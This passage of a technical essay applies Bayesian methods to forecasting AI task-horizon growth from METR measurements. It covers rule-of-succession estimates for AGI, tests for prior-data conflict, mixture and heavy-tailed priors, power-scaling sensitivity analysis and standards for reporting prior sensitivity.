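chance of success in the next trial = 1 ÷ (1/p1 + n/v)

The more virtual successes the prior assumes, the less each failure lowers the chance of success on the next attempt. With one virtual success (v = 1) and a chance of 1/2 on the first attempt (p1 = 1/2), the method is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has failed to occur n times a chance of 1/(n + 2) on the next attempt.

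Suppose the trials start in 1956, the year of the workshop that gave AI its name, and 2026 ends without AGI. That makes 71 failures. With p1 = 1/300 and v = 1:

1. The chance for 2027 is 1 ÷ (300 + 71) = 0.27%.
2. The chance of no success in 2027 is therefore 370/371. In 2028 it is 371/372, and so on.
3. Multiplying ten of these fractions cancels everything except 370/380.
4. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 10/380 = 2.6%.

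| First-trial probability | Virtual successes | Chance of AGI in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1 | 0.9% |
| 1/300 | 0.5 | 2.2% |
| 1/300 | 1 | 2.6% |
| 1/300 | 2 | 2.9% |
| 1/100 | 1 | 5.6% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 12% |

The first-trial probability largely determines the result. With p1 = 1/300 and v = 1, 71 years of failure lowered the ten-year chance only from 3.2% to 2.6%. Davidson chose first-trial probabilities by comparing AGI with other ambitious research goals, which again raises the problem of picking a reference class.

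The definition of a trial is also a judgement. Davidson also considered trials based on research effort or compute. If each 1% increase in the largest training run counts as a trial, compute growth of 5x a year gives about 160 trials a year, and recent years count for far more than the 1960s. None of these versions uses measurements of what AI can do, so the low percentages above are a starting point for someone who knows only that AGI hasn't arrived, rather than an alternative to forecasts that use the horizon data.

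The same method can estimate the probability of a break in the horizon trend. AI Futures Project uses a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. METR's series had run for about seven years by the end of 2025, and the five-model line reaches 125 working years after five more. If each year counts as one trial and there has been no break yet, Laplace's rule gives a 5/13 = 38% chance of a break in those five years. If the speed-up of 2024 counts as a break, there has been one in seven years, and the chance of another in the next five rises to 64%. Neither figure indicates whether the next break would speed up the trend or slow it down.

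## What should a forecaster do when the prior and the data disagree?

The five models from 2025 may already show a break in the trend. Their horizons doubled 3.1 times a year, while the tight prior is centred on the 2019–2025 pace of 1.76. Bayes' rule combines the prior and the data however far apart they are, and the posterior mean doesn't show the size of the gap. The forecaster has to test for the disagreement separately and then decide what caused it.

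### Testing for a conflict

A prior-data conflict means that the data would be surprising if the prior were right. George Box's *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980) splits a Bayesian model into a predictive part, for criticising the model, and a posterior part, for estimation. The forecaster starts with criticism, working out which data the prior and the trend model together predict and how often they would produce data as improbable as the real ones. If they would "hardly ever" do so, Bailey and Box's *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism* (1980) considers the model that the posterior describes "of questionable relevance".

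A surprising result can have two causes. The trend model may be wrong, so that no straight line would make the data likely, or the model may be fine but the prior may favour the wrong slopes. To separate these causes, Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, check the trend model first. They then test the prior using only the part of the data that bears on the unknown slope, which is the fitted slope b̂.

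The fitted slope differs from the prior's centre for two reasons: the true slope may differ from the centre, and the fit has its own error. The variances add, so

gap = |b̂ − m0| ÷ √(s0² + se²)

For the tight prior, the gap between the prior and the data is (3.10 − 1.76) ÷ √(0.25² + 0.53²) = 2.3 standard deviations. If the prior were right, a gap that large would turn up about 2% of the time. Dividing by the prior's standard deviation alone would give 5.3, which wrongly counts the imprecision of the data as evidence against the prior.

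Priors built from other technologies' rates are lognormal, so comparing one with the data requires a logarithmic scale. The prior from all 53 cost trends is centred on 0.10 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of about 0.89 in natural logarithms. The slope estimated from the data is 3.10 doublings a year with a standard error of 0.53, which is 0.53 ÷ 3.10 = 0.17 on that scale. The gap between the slope and the prior's centre is therefore ln(3.10 ÷ 0.10) ÷ √(0.89² + 0.17²) = 3.8 standard deviations.

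| Prior on the growth rate | Centre | Gap (standard deviations) | Chance of a gap this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 1.76 | 2.3 | 2% |
| Wide | 1.76 | 1.2 | 24% |
| METR's older series, in full | 1.70 | 2.5 | 1% |
| Compute and efficiency | 2.20 | 1.2 | 22% |
| All 53 cost trends | 0.10 | 3.8 | under 0.1% |
| The five fastest cost trends | 0.76 | 3.9 | under 0.1% |
| Experience exponents × compute growth | 1.40 | 1.3 | 21% |

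Using only the fastest technologies raises the prior's centre, but their five rates are so similar that the prior also becomes much narrower. It therefore still conflicts with the data.

These percentages treat the noise σ as known. When σ is unknown, Bailey and Box compare the gap with a Student t distribution instead of a normal one. Five points leave three degrees of freedom, which raises the tight prior's 2% to about 10%. Small changes in the data matter as much. With the horizons from METR's earlier task suite, the same five models are 2.9 standard deviations from the tight prior's prediction. If METR's 20% March correction fell entirely on Claude Opus 4.5, the gap would shrink to 1.4 standard deviations.

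So there is no clear line between conflict and agreement. *Robust borrowing in the meta-analytic combined approach*, from the research arm of the drug company Novartis, describes a continuum of "prior–data tension" that nobody can cleanly diagnose. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) proposes a different test, based on how far the posterior moves from the prior. With a normal prior and known noise, this test gives the same 2%, because a larger gap between prior and data always moves the posterior further.

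The test also never finds a conflict when the prior is wide enough, so a forecaster can always remove the warning by widening the prior. *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) warns that doing this biases the analysis. In *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2023) likewise say that nobody should keep retuning priors until their own diagnostic stops giving warnings.

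### How a normal prior hides the conflict

The tight prior and the five models give a posterior mean of 2.01 doublings a year with a standard deviation of 0.23. That standard deviation is computed from 1/s0² + 1/se², which doesn't contain b̂, so disagreement between the prior and the data doesn't widen the posterior. It would have been just as wide if the five models had grown at exactly 1.76 doublings a year.

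The posterior mean is also a compromise between the prior and the data, and may fit neither. If a prior and an estimate are equally precise and six standard deviations apart, the posterior mean is three standard deviations from both. In the five-model example the prior is more precise, so the posterior mean stays within one standard deviation of the prior's centre and about two standard errors below the estimate from the data. *Bayesian Heavy-tailed Models and Conflict Resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews fifty years of work on this problem and finds that models with heavy-tailed distributions usually resolve a conflict by favouring one source and rejecting the other, wholly or partly, as the gap grows.

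In simple cases like this one, when the prior and the data disagree, the estimate moves towards whichever has the lighter tails. Treating σ as unknown gave the data the heavier tails, so the five-model estimate moved towards the tight prior. The same mechanism produced the absurd date of 2068 with the prior from all 53 cost trends.

A forecaster who trusts the measurements more than the prior should therefore give the prior the heavy tails. But there is little evidence on how heavy those tails should be. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi, writing about clinical trials, point out that we may know a lot beforehand about a distribution's centre and spread but very little about its tails, which are crucial when the prior and the data conflict. For example, a forecaster may have good reasons to expect a rate of 1.76 but no idea whether the chance of a rate of 4 is one in a thousand or one in a million.

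### Heavy tails or a mixture

A forecaster can replace the normal prior with a Student t prior that has the same centre and scale. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) sensibly requires such a replacement to give results close to those from the normal prior when the prior and the data don't conflict.

Another option is the robust mixture prior, which combines the informative prior with a broader one. Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014) developed it in *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information* for trials that reuse patient data from earlier trials. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) defines the weight on the broad component as the probability that the older information isn't relevant to the new case. A forecaster can therefore set the weight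 by estimating how likely it is that growth before 2025 is a poor guide to growth in 2025.

Suppose the answer is 20%. We put 80% on the tight prior and 20% on a normal prior with the same centre and a standard deviation of 1.5. The update goes as follows:

1. Find how probable a slope of 3.10 is under each component. The density is 0.050 under the tight one and 0.176 under the broad one, so the data favour the broad one by a factor of 3.5.
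2. Multiply by the starting weights: 0.8 × 0.050 = 0.040 and 0.2 × 0.176 = 0.035.
3. Rescale. The tight component keeps 53% of the weight, down from 80%.
4. Update each component separately with the weighting formula. The tight one gives a mean of 2.01 and the broad one 2.95.
5. Average them: 0.53 × 2.01 + 0.47 × 2.95 = 2.45 doublings a year.

At that rate, the horizon reaches a working month (167 hours) in early December 2027. The next table shows how each prior would affect the result if the slope from the five models were different but had the same standard error.

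| Observed slope | Mean, tight normal prior | Mean, Student t prior (3 degrees of freedom) | Mean, mixture | Weight left on the tight component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.90 | 1.97 | 1.98 | 85% |
| 3.1 | 2.01 | 2.25 | 2.45 | 53% |
| 4.0 | 2.17 | 3.27 | 3.72 | 2% |

With data at 2.5, the three priors give nearly the same estimate. At 4.0, the normal prior still keeps the estimate near 2, while the other two give the old pace little weight. The real data fall between these values, where the choice of prior matters and the data don't settle which component is right.

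The mixture's mean of 2.45 is a poor summary here because it lies on the slope between the posterior's two humps, a tall one at 2.0 and a low one near 2.95. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, treat strongly separated humps as a sign of an unresolved conflict, and measure the separation by comparing each peak with the dip between them. Here the lower peak is only 1.16 times as high as the dip, so the separation is mild. Reporting both cases is still more informative than reporting the mean, with about even odds between a date around May 2028 and one around August 2027. The 80% range for the date runs from May 2027 to August 2028, which covers most of the separate ranges from the flat and tight priors.

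Making the broad component very wide favors the tight component, even though it may seem open-minded. With a standard deviation of 15 instead of 1.5, the broad component spreads its probability over absurd growth rates and gives little to 3.10, so the tight component's posterior weight rises from 53% to 88%. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, show that many pairs of weight and width lead to practically the same posterior, so the two have to be chosen together. A forecaster who wanted the width of 15 could bring the posterior weight back to 53% by starting the tight component at 38% instead of 80%.

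Raising the starting weight on the tight component from 80% to 95% moves the date to March 2028, and lowering it to 50% moves the date to September 2027. With σ unknown, the tight component keeps about two thirds of the weight instead of 53%, because noisy data are weaker evidence against it. The 80% is only an illustration, picked with the five horizons already known. In a real forecast, the forecaster should choose the weight before seeing the data.

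### What could have caused the gap?

A mixture allows for the old pace being irrelevant, but it doesn't explain why the prior and the data disagree. The trend may have changed in 2024, when developers began training models to reason. Or the old trend may be continuing, and the recent run is partly luck or measurement error. The prior may also have come from the wrong class of evidence. These explanations lead to different forecasts.

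The priors based on technology costs most likely conflict with the data because they use the wrong reference class. A break in the trend in 2024 can't explain the conflict, because METR's long-run rate of 1.86 already exceeds all 53 cost trends. The prior that adjusts for compute growth doesn't conflict with the data.

The tight prior is harder to judge because it comes from the same measure as the data. The finding that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI is a reason to discount the old pace. That reason doesn't depend on having seen the new pace, so it deserves more trust than one invented after the conflict appeared.

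If the trend really changed, other measures should have changed at about the same time. *METR Time Horizons* checks this and finds that progress on Epoch AI's capability index also became roughly twice as fast in early 2024. Errors in METR's tasks are unlikely to have caused both speed-ups, but developers concentrating on skills that benchmarks test could have.

If luck or measurement is responsible, the speed-up should depend on how we score the models. The recent gap between growth rates at 50% and 80% success fits this explanation. A commenter on the same post reported that some METR staff also suspected noise in the 50% figures for several recent models. The post's author found that plausible but wanted to see a few more models first.

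New models should eventually separate the explanations. We can extend the five-model data to a model released in November 2026:

- If growth continues at 3.1 doublings a year, its horizon is about 50 hours.
- If the true rate was 1.76 all along and the 2025 models got lucky, it is about 13 hours.
- If growth was 3.1 until the end of 2025 and 1.76 afterwards, it is about 22 hours.

The first two are nearly two doublings apart, well beyond the usual scatter. But 22 and 50 hours are both above the older suite's 16-hour limit, so it can't distinguish them. The longer tasks in METR's November update are better suited to this, provided METR also runs 2025 models on them.

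### Is the speed-up temporary?

The argument that growth will slow again is that reinforcement learning used only a small part of training budgets at first, so developers could increase it very quickly without spending much more in total. Suppose it started at 1% of training compute and grew 50-fold a year while the total grew 5-fold. Its share would rise tenfold a year and reach the whole budget after two years. From then on it could grow no faster than the total. If the rapid growth of reinforcement learning caused the rapid growth of horizons, the growth of horizons should then slow too.

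*METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to one doubling every seven months, but adds that the gains already made would remain. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months leave horizons about ten times as long as the old pace would have, equivalent to two extra years at that pace. The post gives a related argument, which it attributes to Toby Ord, that recent gains came mainly from letting models do more computation when they answer. That approach would also run into rising costs.

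One reply is that the same history shows a large advance can need little extra compute. Developers found one such method and may find another before it runs out. The post makes this point, and lists better tools for AI agents, models that continue learning after training, and AI's help with research as reasons growth might even accelerate. None of these shows that the next method will arrive before the current one runs out.

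The evidence so far is mixed. One commenter read the 80% horizons as nearly flat after GPT-4, rising steeply while reinforcement learning expanded, and returning to the earlier slope after o3, as the argument predicts. The 50% horizons and METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent pace show no such clear slowdown. Figures for reinforcement learning's share of training compute would be more direct evidence.

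If a forecaster accepts the argument, the old pace would be a bad prior for 2025 but a good one for 2028, and no single growth rate b can represent that. If growth falls from 3.1 to 1.71 doublings a year (one every seven months) at the start of 2027, the horizon reaches a working month in November 2027 instead of July, and 125 working years in early 2034 instead of November 2030. Some forecasters instead allow for a temporary surge by lowering the present growth rate. The AI Futures Project's median doubling time of 5.5 months in late 2025, for example, was longer than the recent trend implied. This approach is simpler, but it makes the near-term forecast too slow if the surge lasts another year.

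### A check on Claude Opus 4.6

Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, wasn't in the five-model fit, so it provides a small test of the forecasts. Extending the fitted lines to that date gives a horizon of about 9 hours with the flat prior, about 5.5 hours with the tight prior, and 6.7 hours with the mixture's mean rate. METR estimated about 12 hours, which is above all three and closest to the flat prior's forecast.

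How strongly this counts against the tight prior depends on how noisy the 12-hour estimate is. If Opus 4.6 scatters around the trend like the other five models, the result is about 50 times as probable under the flat prior's forecast as under the tight prior's, and the tight component's weight in the mixture would fall from 53% to 3%. But METR's interval reaches down to 5.3 hours, which corresponds to an error of about 0.6 doublings, twice the scatter of the other five. With that error, the result is only 3.5 times as probable under the flat prior's forecast, and the tight component keeps a weight of 26%.

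The comparison also mixes horizons from before and after METR's March correction. Without the correction, Opus 4.6 might have had a horizon of 15 hours, and the miss would be larger. The shared-slope fit gives 8.4 hours, which is near the flat prior's prediction, but that fit would also change the five earlier horizons.

Even taken at face value, one model's result can't show why it didn't fit the old pace. A lasting change in pace in 2024, a surge that ends in 2027, or a lucky measurement near the suite's ceiling would each have produced a high reading in February 2026.

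## How should prior sensitivity be reported?

Prior sensitivity is how much a forecast changes when the forecaster changes the prior. In the five-model example, a flat prior gives a 92% chance that the time horizon reaches one working month (167 hours) by the end of 2027. The tight prior, centred on the 2019–2025 pace, gives a 6% chance from the same five measurements.

To judge a forecast made from few data, the reader needs to know what the prior was and where it came from. The forecaster should also give the dates that follow from the prior alone, the dates after adding the data, and the dates under other priors that a reasonable person might hold.

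### What the published standards ask for

The most detailed standards come from psychology and medicine. Kruschke (2021), in *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines*, asks authors to justify the prior as well as state it, and to check that data simulated from it look the way earlier knowledge says they should. The sensitivity analysis then depends on the kind of prior:

- If the prior is meant to be vague, show that other vague priors give similar results.
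- If it draws on earlier research, show the result from a vague prior or from several differently informed ones.
- If it is a software default, vary its settings.
- If someone will base a decision on the result, say whether a different prior would change the decision.

A report should give the forecast's central estimate and interval under each alternative prior. Few authors do this. Kruschke cites a survey of 99 applied Bayesian articles, of which 56% left out the numbers that define the prior and 88% didn't test how the prior affected the result.

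The WAMBS checklist, from Depaoli and van de Schoot's *Improving Transparency and Replication in Bayesian Statistics* (2017), lists the influence of priors as one of three main dangers, along with misreading the results and reporting them badly. It divides its ten points into those to check before fitting the model and those to check afterwards. This order matters for growth forecasts because a forecaster who looks at the milestone dates the prior implies only after fitting the data will be tempted to adjust the prior.

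The most recent text is the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), which the US drug regulator issued as a non-binding draft in January. It recommends that companies fix the prior in the trial's protocol and describe every source behind it. They should also list the sources they left out, with reasons, and explain how they avoided picking only favourable studies. They should quantify the prior's influence, for example by reporting the estimate from the prior alone and the number of patients whose data would carry as much information as the prior. After the trial, they should report any conflict between the prior and the data, and show the results for priors that borrow more or less from earlier evidence.

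A growth forecaster could adopt nearly all of this. The list of omitted sources would be especially useful, because published growth rates for AI benchmarks range from 0.6 to more than 5 doublings a year, and the prior depends on which of them the forecaster chooses to cite.

The drug industry's trade group, PhRMA, objected to the paperwork, arguing that the FDA draft could discourage noninformative priors because they contain less information to justify and check, according to the regulatory-affairs society RAPS. The objection is fair for many trials, where the data overwhelm such a prior, but less convincing when there are only five data points. The FDA draft warns that a prior can look neutral for one quantity and imply something unintended about another. For example, a flat prior on doubling times implies a prior on growth rates that isn't flat.

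A forecaster can't try every alternative prior. Even a straight-line model has four prior settings, a centre and a spread for the growth rate and two for the noise, and trying three values of each would make 81 combinations. Kruschke suggests choosing alternatives that matter in theory or that would answer a reasonable sceptic. For the five models, the obvious sceptics are someone who thinks the old pace still holds and someone who thinks it no longer applies.

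### A report on the five models

The report should start with a plain description of the main prior. For the tight prior, it could read as follows:

> The prior on the growth rate is normal, with a mean of 1.76 doublings a year and a standard deviation of 0.25. The mean comes from the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to early 2025. Their interval implies a standard deviation of 0.17, and the forecaster widened this to 0.25 by judgement. Two of the five models also contributed to the 207-day figure. The five horizons were already public when the forecaster chose this prior.

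The last two sentences are unflattering, but a reader needs them to know how independent the prior is of the data.

The next table gives the main results. The mixture prior puts 80% of its weight on the tight prior and 20% on a much broader one. Each date uses the posterior mean growth rate, and the 80% range is in brackets.

| Prior | Prior weight | Growth rate (doublings a year) | One working month | 125 working years |
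|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0% | 3.10 | July 2027 (March–December 2027) | November 2030 (January 2030–April 2032) |
| Wide | 22% | 2.81 | September 2027 (May 2027–February 2028) | June 2031 (June 2030–December 2032) |
| Mixture | 49% | 2.45 | December 2027 (May 2027–August 2028) | March 2032 (July 2030–July 2034) |
| Tight | 82% | 2.01 | May 2028 (January–October 2028) | August 2033 (August 2032–December 2034) |

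(The mixture has no fixed prior weight. Its 49% is how far the posterior mean has moved from the data's estimate towards the prior's centre, and different data would change it.)

A second table shows what the data added to each prior. The flat prior alone gives no dates because it spreads its probability over an unlimited range.

| Prior | Working month, prior alone (80% range) | Chance by end of 2027, prior alone | Chance by end of 2027, with data | Chance by end of 2028, with data |
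|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | none | none | 92% | above 99% |
| Wide | July 2027–March 2036 | 27% | 83% | above 99% |
| Mixture | February 2028–September 2029 | 8% | 44% | 98% |
| Tight | April 2028–May 2029 | 1% | 6% | 96% |

Before the data are added, the three informative priors share a median date of September 2028, but the 80% range spans almost nine years under the wide prior and only 13 months under the tight one. Adding the data from the five models raises the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2027 from 27% to 83% under the wide prior, but only from 1% to 6% under the tight one.

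The last two columns also show that sensitivity depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to prepare for month-long tasks by the end of 2027 would reach almost opposite conclusions under the flat and tight priors. For the end of 2028, the milestone is very likely under all four priors. Treating the noise as unknown lowers the tight prior's 96% to about 87%, which is still high. These percentages all assume that the trend stays straight, so the report also has to cover other curves.

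### Why the slope alone isn't enough

The flat and tight priors differ by 1.1 doublings a year, which moves the 125-year date about three times as far as the working-month date. A reader can't see this from the slope, so a forecaster should report sensitivity for each milestone and for any deadline that matters.

The mixture shows another reason. Its mean growth rate gives a date in early December 2027, but its median date is in early February 2028. The mean growth rate is higher than the median rate because the posterior has a second hump at faster growth rates. Someone who tested only the mean growth rate would report a date two months earlier than the median date.

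Kallioinen and colleagues reach the same view using more complicated models. In one case, they fitted a curve to head acceleration in a simulated motorcycle crash. After a correction, the priors still affected several of the model's parameters, but the predictions were no longer sensitive to the priors. The researchers advise modellers to check how priors affect the quantities they care about, rather than parameters with no clear meaning.

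Different assumptions about the curve's shape should be reported in separate rows. In the next table, growth starts at the rates estimated under the flat and tight priors, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the same time, or 10% more.

| Each doubling takes | Working month, flat prior | Working month, tight prior | 125 working years, flat prior | 125 working years, tight prior |
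|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | March 2027 | December 2027 | June 2028 | November 2029 |
| The same time | July 2027 | May 2028 | November 2030 | August 2033 |
| 10% more time | November 2027 | November 2028 | November 2036 | October 2042 |

For a working month, the slope prior and the shape matter about equally. For 125 working years the shape matters much more, and the two sources of uncertainty multiply, so the dates run from 2028 to 2042. (This is a simplification, because a full analysis would refit the slope for each shape.)

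Listing the date for each shape in a separate row lets readers apply their own probabilities to the shapes. A single average date would mostly reflect the probabilities the forecaster chose, because five models provide almost no evidence about which shape is right.

### Power-scaling, step by step

For a straight line with normal errors, a formula gives the answer under any normal prior. Larger models have no such formula. Software instead draws thousands of random values from the posterior, which can take hours, and repeating that for every alternative is a common reason to skip the sensitivity analysis. Power-scaling avoids most of the repetition by reusing the original draws. For the tight prior it works like this:

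1. Fit the model once and keep, say, 4,000 growth rates drawn from the posterior.
2. Choose a power α. Raising the prior to the power 2 doubles its strength, and raising it to 0.5 halves it. A normal prior's standard deviation is divided by √α, so 0.25 becomes 0.18 or 0.35.
3. Give each draw a weight equal to its prior density raised to the power α − 1. (The new posterior is proportional to prior^α × likelihood, and the draws came from prior × likelihood. Dividing the first by the second leaves prior^(α − 1).)
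4. Recalculate the mean, the range and the milestone dates from the weighted draws.
5. Do the same with the likelihood, which is roughly like having more or fewer independent observations.

When the tight prior's strength doubles, a draw of 1.8 doublings a year counts 25 times as much as a draw of 2.4, because the prior is 25 times as dense at 1.8 as at 2.4. When its strength halves, the draw of 2.4 counts five times as much as the draw of 1.8. If a few draws have nearly all the weight, the result is unreliable. The software from Kallioinen and colleagues smooths the largest weights and warns the user when smoothing isn't enough.

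To turn the change into one number, they compare cumulative curves, which show how much of the posterior lies below each growth rate. Their measure, the cumulative Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0 when the old and new curves are identical and can't exceed 1. They strengthen and weaken the prior by 1% and calculate

sensitivity = (distance when weakened + distance when strengthened) ÷ (2 × log2(1.01))

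Dividing by the logarithm expresses the result per doubling of strength. They treat 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a normal posterior, a value of 0.05 means roughly that doubling the strength shifts the mean by 0.3 standard deviations or changes the width by about 30%. The threshold is a convention, and they invite modellers to adapt it.

Under the tight prior, the posterior mean is 2.01 with a standard deviation of 0.23. Doubling the prior's strength lowers the mean to 1.90, a shift of 0.5 standard deviations, and moves the working-month date to July 2028 and the 125-year date to January 2034. Halving it raises the mean to 2.18, a shift of 0.7 standard deviations, and moves the dates to March 2028 and January 2033. Both shifts in the mean are well above 0.3 standard deviations.

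### Conflict or weak data?

A forecast can be sensitive to the prior because the prior disagrees with the data or because the data contain little information. Varying the strength of both the prior and the likelihood helps to tell these cases apart. If the prior and the data conflict, strengthening the prior moves the posterior mean one way and strengthening the likelihood moves it the other. If the data are weak, the posterior responds mainly to changes in the prior.

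Kallioinen and colleagues found a conflict between the prior and the data in a model that predicts body fat from thirteen measurements, such as the size of the abdomen and the wrist. They had given every coefficient the same prior. Wrist size varies far less between people than abdomen size, so its coefficient has to be larger, and the shared prior, though vague for the abdomen, was strong for the wrist. The wrist coefficient's sensitivity scores were 0.12 for the prior and 0.09 for the likelihood. Although nothing in the original estimates had looked wrong, priors matched to each measurement's scale moved the wrist coefficient's estimate from −1.45 to −1.86.

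Their example of weak data uses 200 Swiss banknotes, half of them counterfeit. The measurements separate the two kinds perfectly, so the data show that the coefficients are large but not how large. All six coefficients were sensitive to the prior, and most hardly responded to the likelihood, a problem that narrowing or widening the prior wouldn't fix.

The five models have both problems. The table compares the tight and wide priors on the slope with a prior on the bend, which is how much the growth rate changes each year. The prior on the bend is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Shifts in the mean are measured in posterior standard deviations.

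| Prior | Mean shifts when prior is halved | Mean shifts when data are halved | Posterior widens when prior is halved | Posterior widens when data are halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight, on the slope | 0.75 | 0.49 | 30% | 5% |
| Wide, on the slope | 0.27 | 0.40 | 6% | 28% |
| On the bend | 0.14 | 0.07 | 39% | 1% |

With the tight prior, the mean moves a long way in both tests and in opposite directions, which is the pattern expected when the prior and the data conflict. The small figure in the last column shows that the data are also weak compared with this prior. For the bend, the data are uninformative, because the mean barely moves and the width depends almost entirely on the prior. With the wide prior, which many people would call vague, the sensitivity of the mean is close to the threshold, but the width comes mostly from the data.

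The mixture is the most sensitive prior. Doubling its strength lowers the mean growth rate from 2.45 to about 1.95 doublings a year and moves the working-month date to June 2028, while halving it raises the mean to about 2.85 and moves the date to August 2027. Before scaling, the mixture is about 23 times as dense at 2 doublings a year as at 3. Doubling the strength squares the prior, and therefore that ratio, so the slow hump dominates. A mixture handles a conflict between prior and data more sensibly than a normal prior does, but its result depends on how much the forecaster trusts the old pace. Reports should show how the forecast changes as that level of trust varies.

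### What power-scaling misses

Power-scaling makes a normal prior narrower or wider but doesn't move its centre, so forecasters have to test separately how the forecast would change if the prior were centred on 2.8 instead of 1.76. It also has no effect on flat priors, because a constant raised to any power is still a constant.

This makes the result depend on the scale. If the software draws doubling times and the prior is flat in doubling time, the sensitivity is zero. Expressed in terms of the growth rate b, the same prior is proportional to 1/b², and doubling its strength makes it 1/b⁴, which puts much more weight on slow growth. Readers who saw only the zero would learn nothing about the effect of the choice of scale.

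The test measures only the effects of small changes, so it can miss the effect of a very different prior. Kallioinen and colleagues reanalysed a treatment trial for children with ear infections using a badly chosen prior on how much the children differ. The test flagged that parameter but not the treatment effects, even though those also changed under a reasonable prior. In a simulation, the posterior became less sensitive to the likelihood once a conflicting prior was strong enough to dominate, so an extreme conflict can look like weak data.

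Their advice against retuning priors to remove the warnings still allows correcting mistakes. In the body-fat case, they changed the prior because it was unintentionally informative. A forecaster who chose the tight prior on purpose and can defend it should report a high sensitivity score, but may not need to change anything.

### Working backwards from a date

Readers often start with a date in mind, so it also helps to ask which prior would produce it. Suppose someone expects the horizon to reach a working month at the start of 2028. That takes 2.36 doublings a year. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the prior has 82% of the weight, and rearranging the weighting formula gives

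centre needed = (2.36 − 0.18 × 3.10) ÷ 0.82 ≈ 2.2

A growth rate of 2.2 means a doubling time of 166 days, the fast end of the 95% interval that Kwa and colleagues gave for 2019 to early 2025. Getting this date by moving the prior's centre to 2.2 therefore requires confidence in the fastest pace within that interval. A forecaster who keeps the centre at 1.76 can get the same date by raising the standard deviation from 0.25 to about 0.48.

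| Working month at the start of | Growth rate needed | Centre needed, standard deviation 0.25 | Centre needed, standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| 2028 | 2.4 | 2.2 | −0.3 |
| 2029 | 1.6 | 1.3 | −3.8 |

The last column shows that a weak prior has little effect on the forecast. With a standard deviation of 1, the forecaster would have to expect horizons to shrink in order to delay the milestone to the start of 2028. People who disagree about whether the date is late 2027 or 2029 are therefore disagreeing mostly about how confident to be in the old pace, and less about what that pace was.

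Kruschke recommends a similar calculation for choosing between hypotheses. If the data favour one hypothesis by a factor of 10, a reader who wants to end up 95% sure of it must have given it a prior probability of at least 65.5%. In the mixture, the five models favour the broad component over the tight one, which represents the old pace, by a factor of 3.5. To end up 95% sure that the old pace still applies, a forecaster would have to start 98.5% sure of it. To end up 95% sure that it doesn't, the forecaster would have to start 84% sure, so these data can't bring someone who starts undecided to 95% either way.

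### Can readers pick the answer they like?

Unlike a single forecast, a table with four priors and three curve shapes doesn't commit its author to one answer, so almost any reader can find a date in it that suits them. A company that wants to sound urgent can quote July 2027, and an official who would rather wait can quote the tight prior's 6% chance by the end of that year.

Forecasters can name a main prior before the data arrive and present the others as checks on it. The FDA draft recommends that companies specify a main prior in advance and plan the alternatives too. It also says companies can benefit from deciding how to borrow from earlier trials before seeing those trials' results. Similarly, an AI forecaster could decide how much to discount an older benchmark series before calculating its slope. Forecasters can still do this for the models of 2027, though it is too late for those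 of 2025. Fixing a prior in advance removes the suspicion that its author picked it for the answer, but the prior may still be a bad one.

Forecasters can also label priors by the position they represent. The FDA draft describes sceptical priors, under which large benefits are unlikely, and enthusiastic priors, under which they are more likely. It says sceptical priors haven't been standard practice in drug development but could suit a field where similar drugs have failed. In AI, a sceptical prior favours slow growth if the claim is that progress will be fast, and fast growth if the claim is that there is plenty of time.

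The tight prior can serve as the slow one. For a fast one, we can centre a prior on METR's rate since 2024, 4.1 doublings a year, with the same standard deviation of 0.25. It puts the working-month milestone at the end of February 2027, though it counts the five models twice, since METR's fit includes them. If the trend stays straight, the milestone arrives before 2029 under both priors, but by the end of 2027 only under the fast one. So the table supports some answers better than others, and a reader who quotes one row can be asked to defend its prior.

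The best reply is to score the priors on later data. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* for a related problem, predicting how often an AI system will succeed on a new benchmark from 0 to 31 of its results. They centred their prior using 17.7 million public results and gave it the weight of two observations, so after 31 results the prior has 2/33, or about 6%, of the total weight. They then tested ten versions of the prior on the same 79 system-benchmark pairs, scoring each version by the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, where lower is better.

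| Prior's centre | Worth how many observations | Score across all sample sizes | Score after 31 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| From public results | 2 | 0.200 | 0.174 |
| From public results | 32 | 0.229 | 0.192 |
| 50% for every system | 2 | 0.200 | 0.174 |
| 10% for every system | 2 | 0.242 | 0.175 |

The prior built from millions of results did no better than starting at 50%. A badly placed centre hurt the early predictions, but its effect had almost vanished after 31 results. An overconfident prior still hurt predictions at that point, even with a sensible centre. The ranking is exploratory because Ergun and colleagues had used the same 79 combinations while developing the method, but it suggests that forecasters should put at least as much effort into justifying a prior's width as its centre.

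Growth forecasters can't replay hundreds of cases, because they get only a few new frontier models a year. The result for the first model after the five, Claude Opus 4.6, was 3.5 to 50 times as likely under the flat prior as under the tight one, depending on how noisy the measurement was. Forecasters can still publish what each prior predicts for the next model. For a model released in late November 2026, the tight prior predicts a horizon of about 17 hours and the flat prior about 50 hours, so the comparison needs METR's newer, longer tasks.
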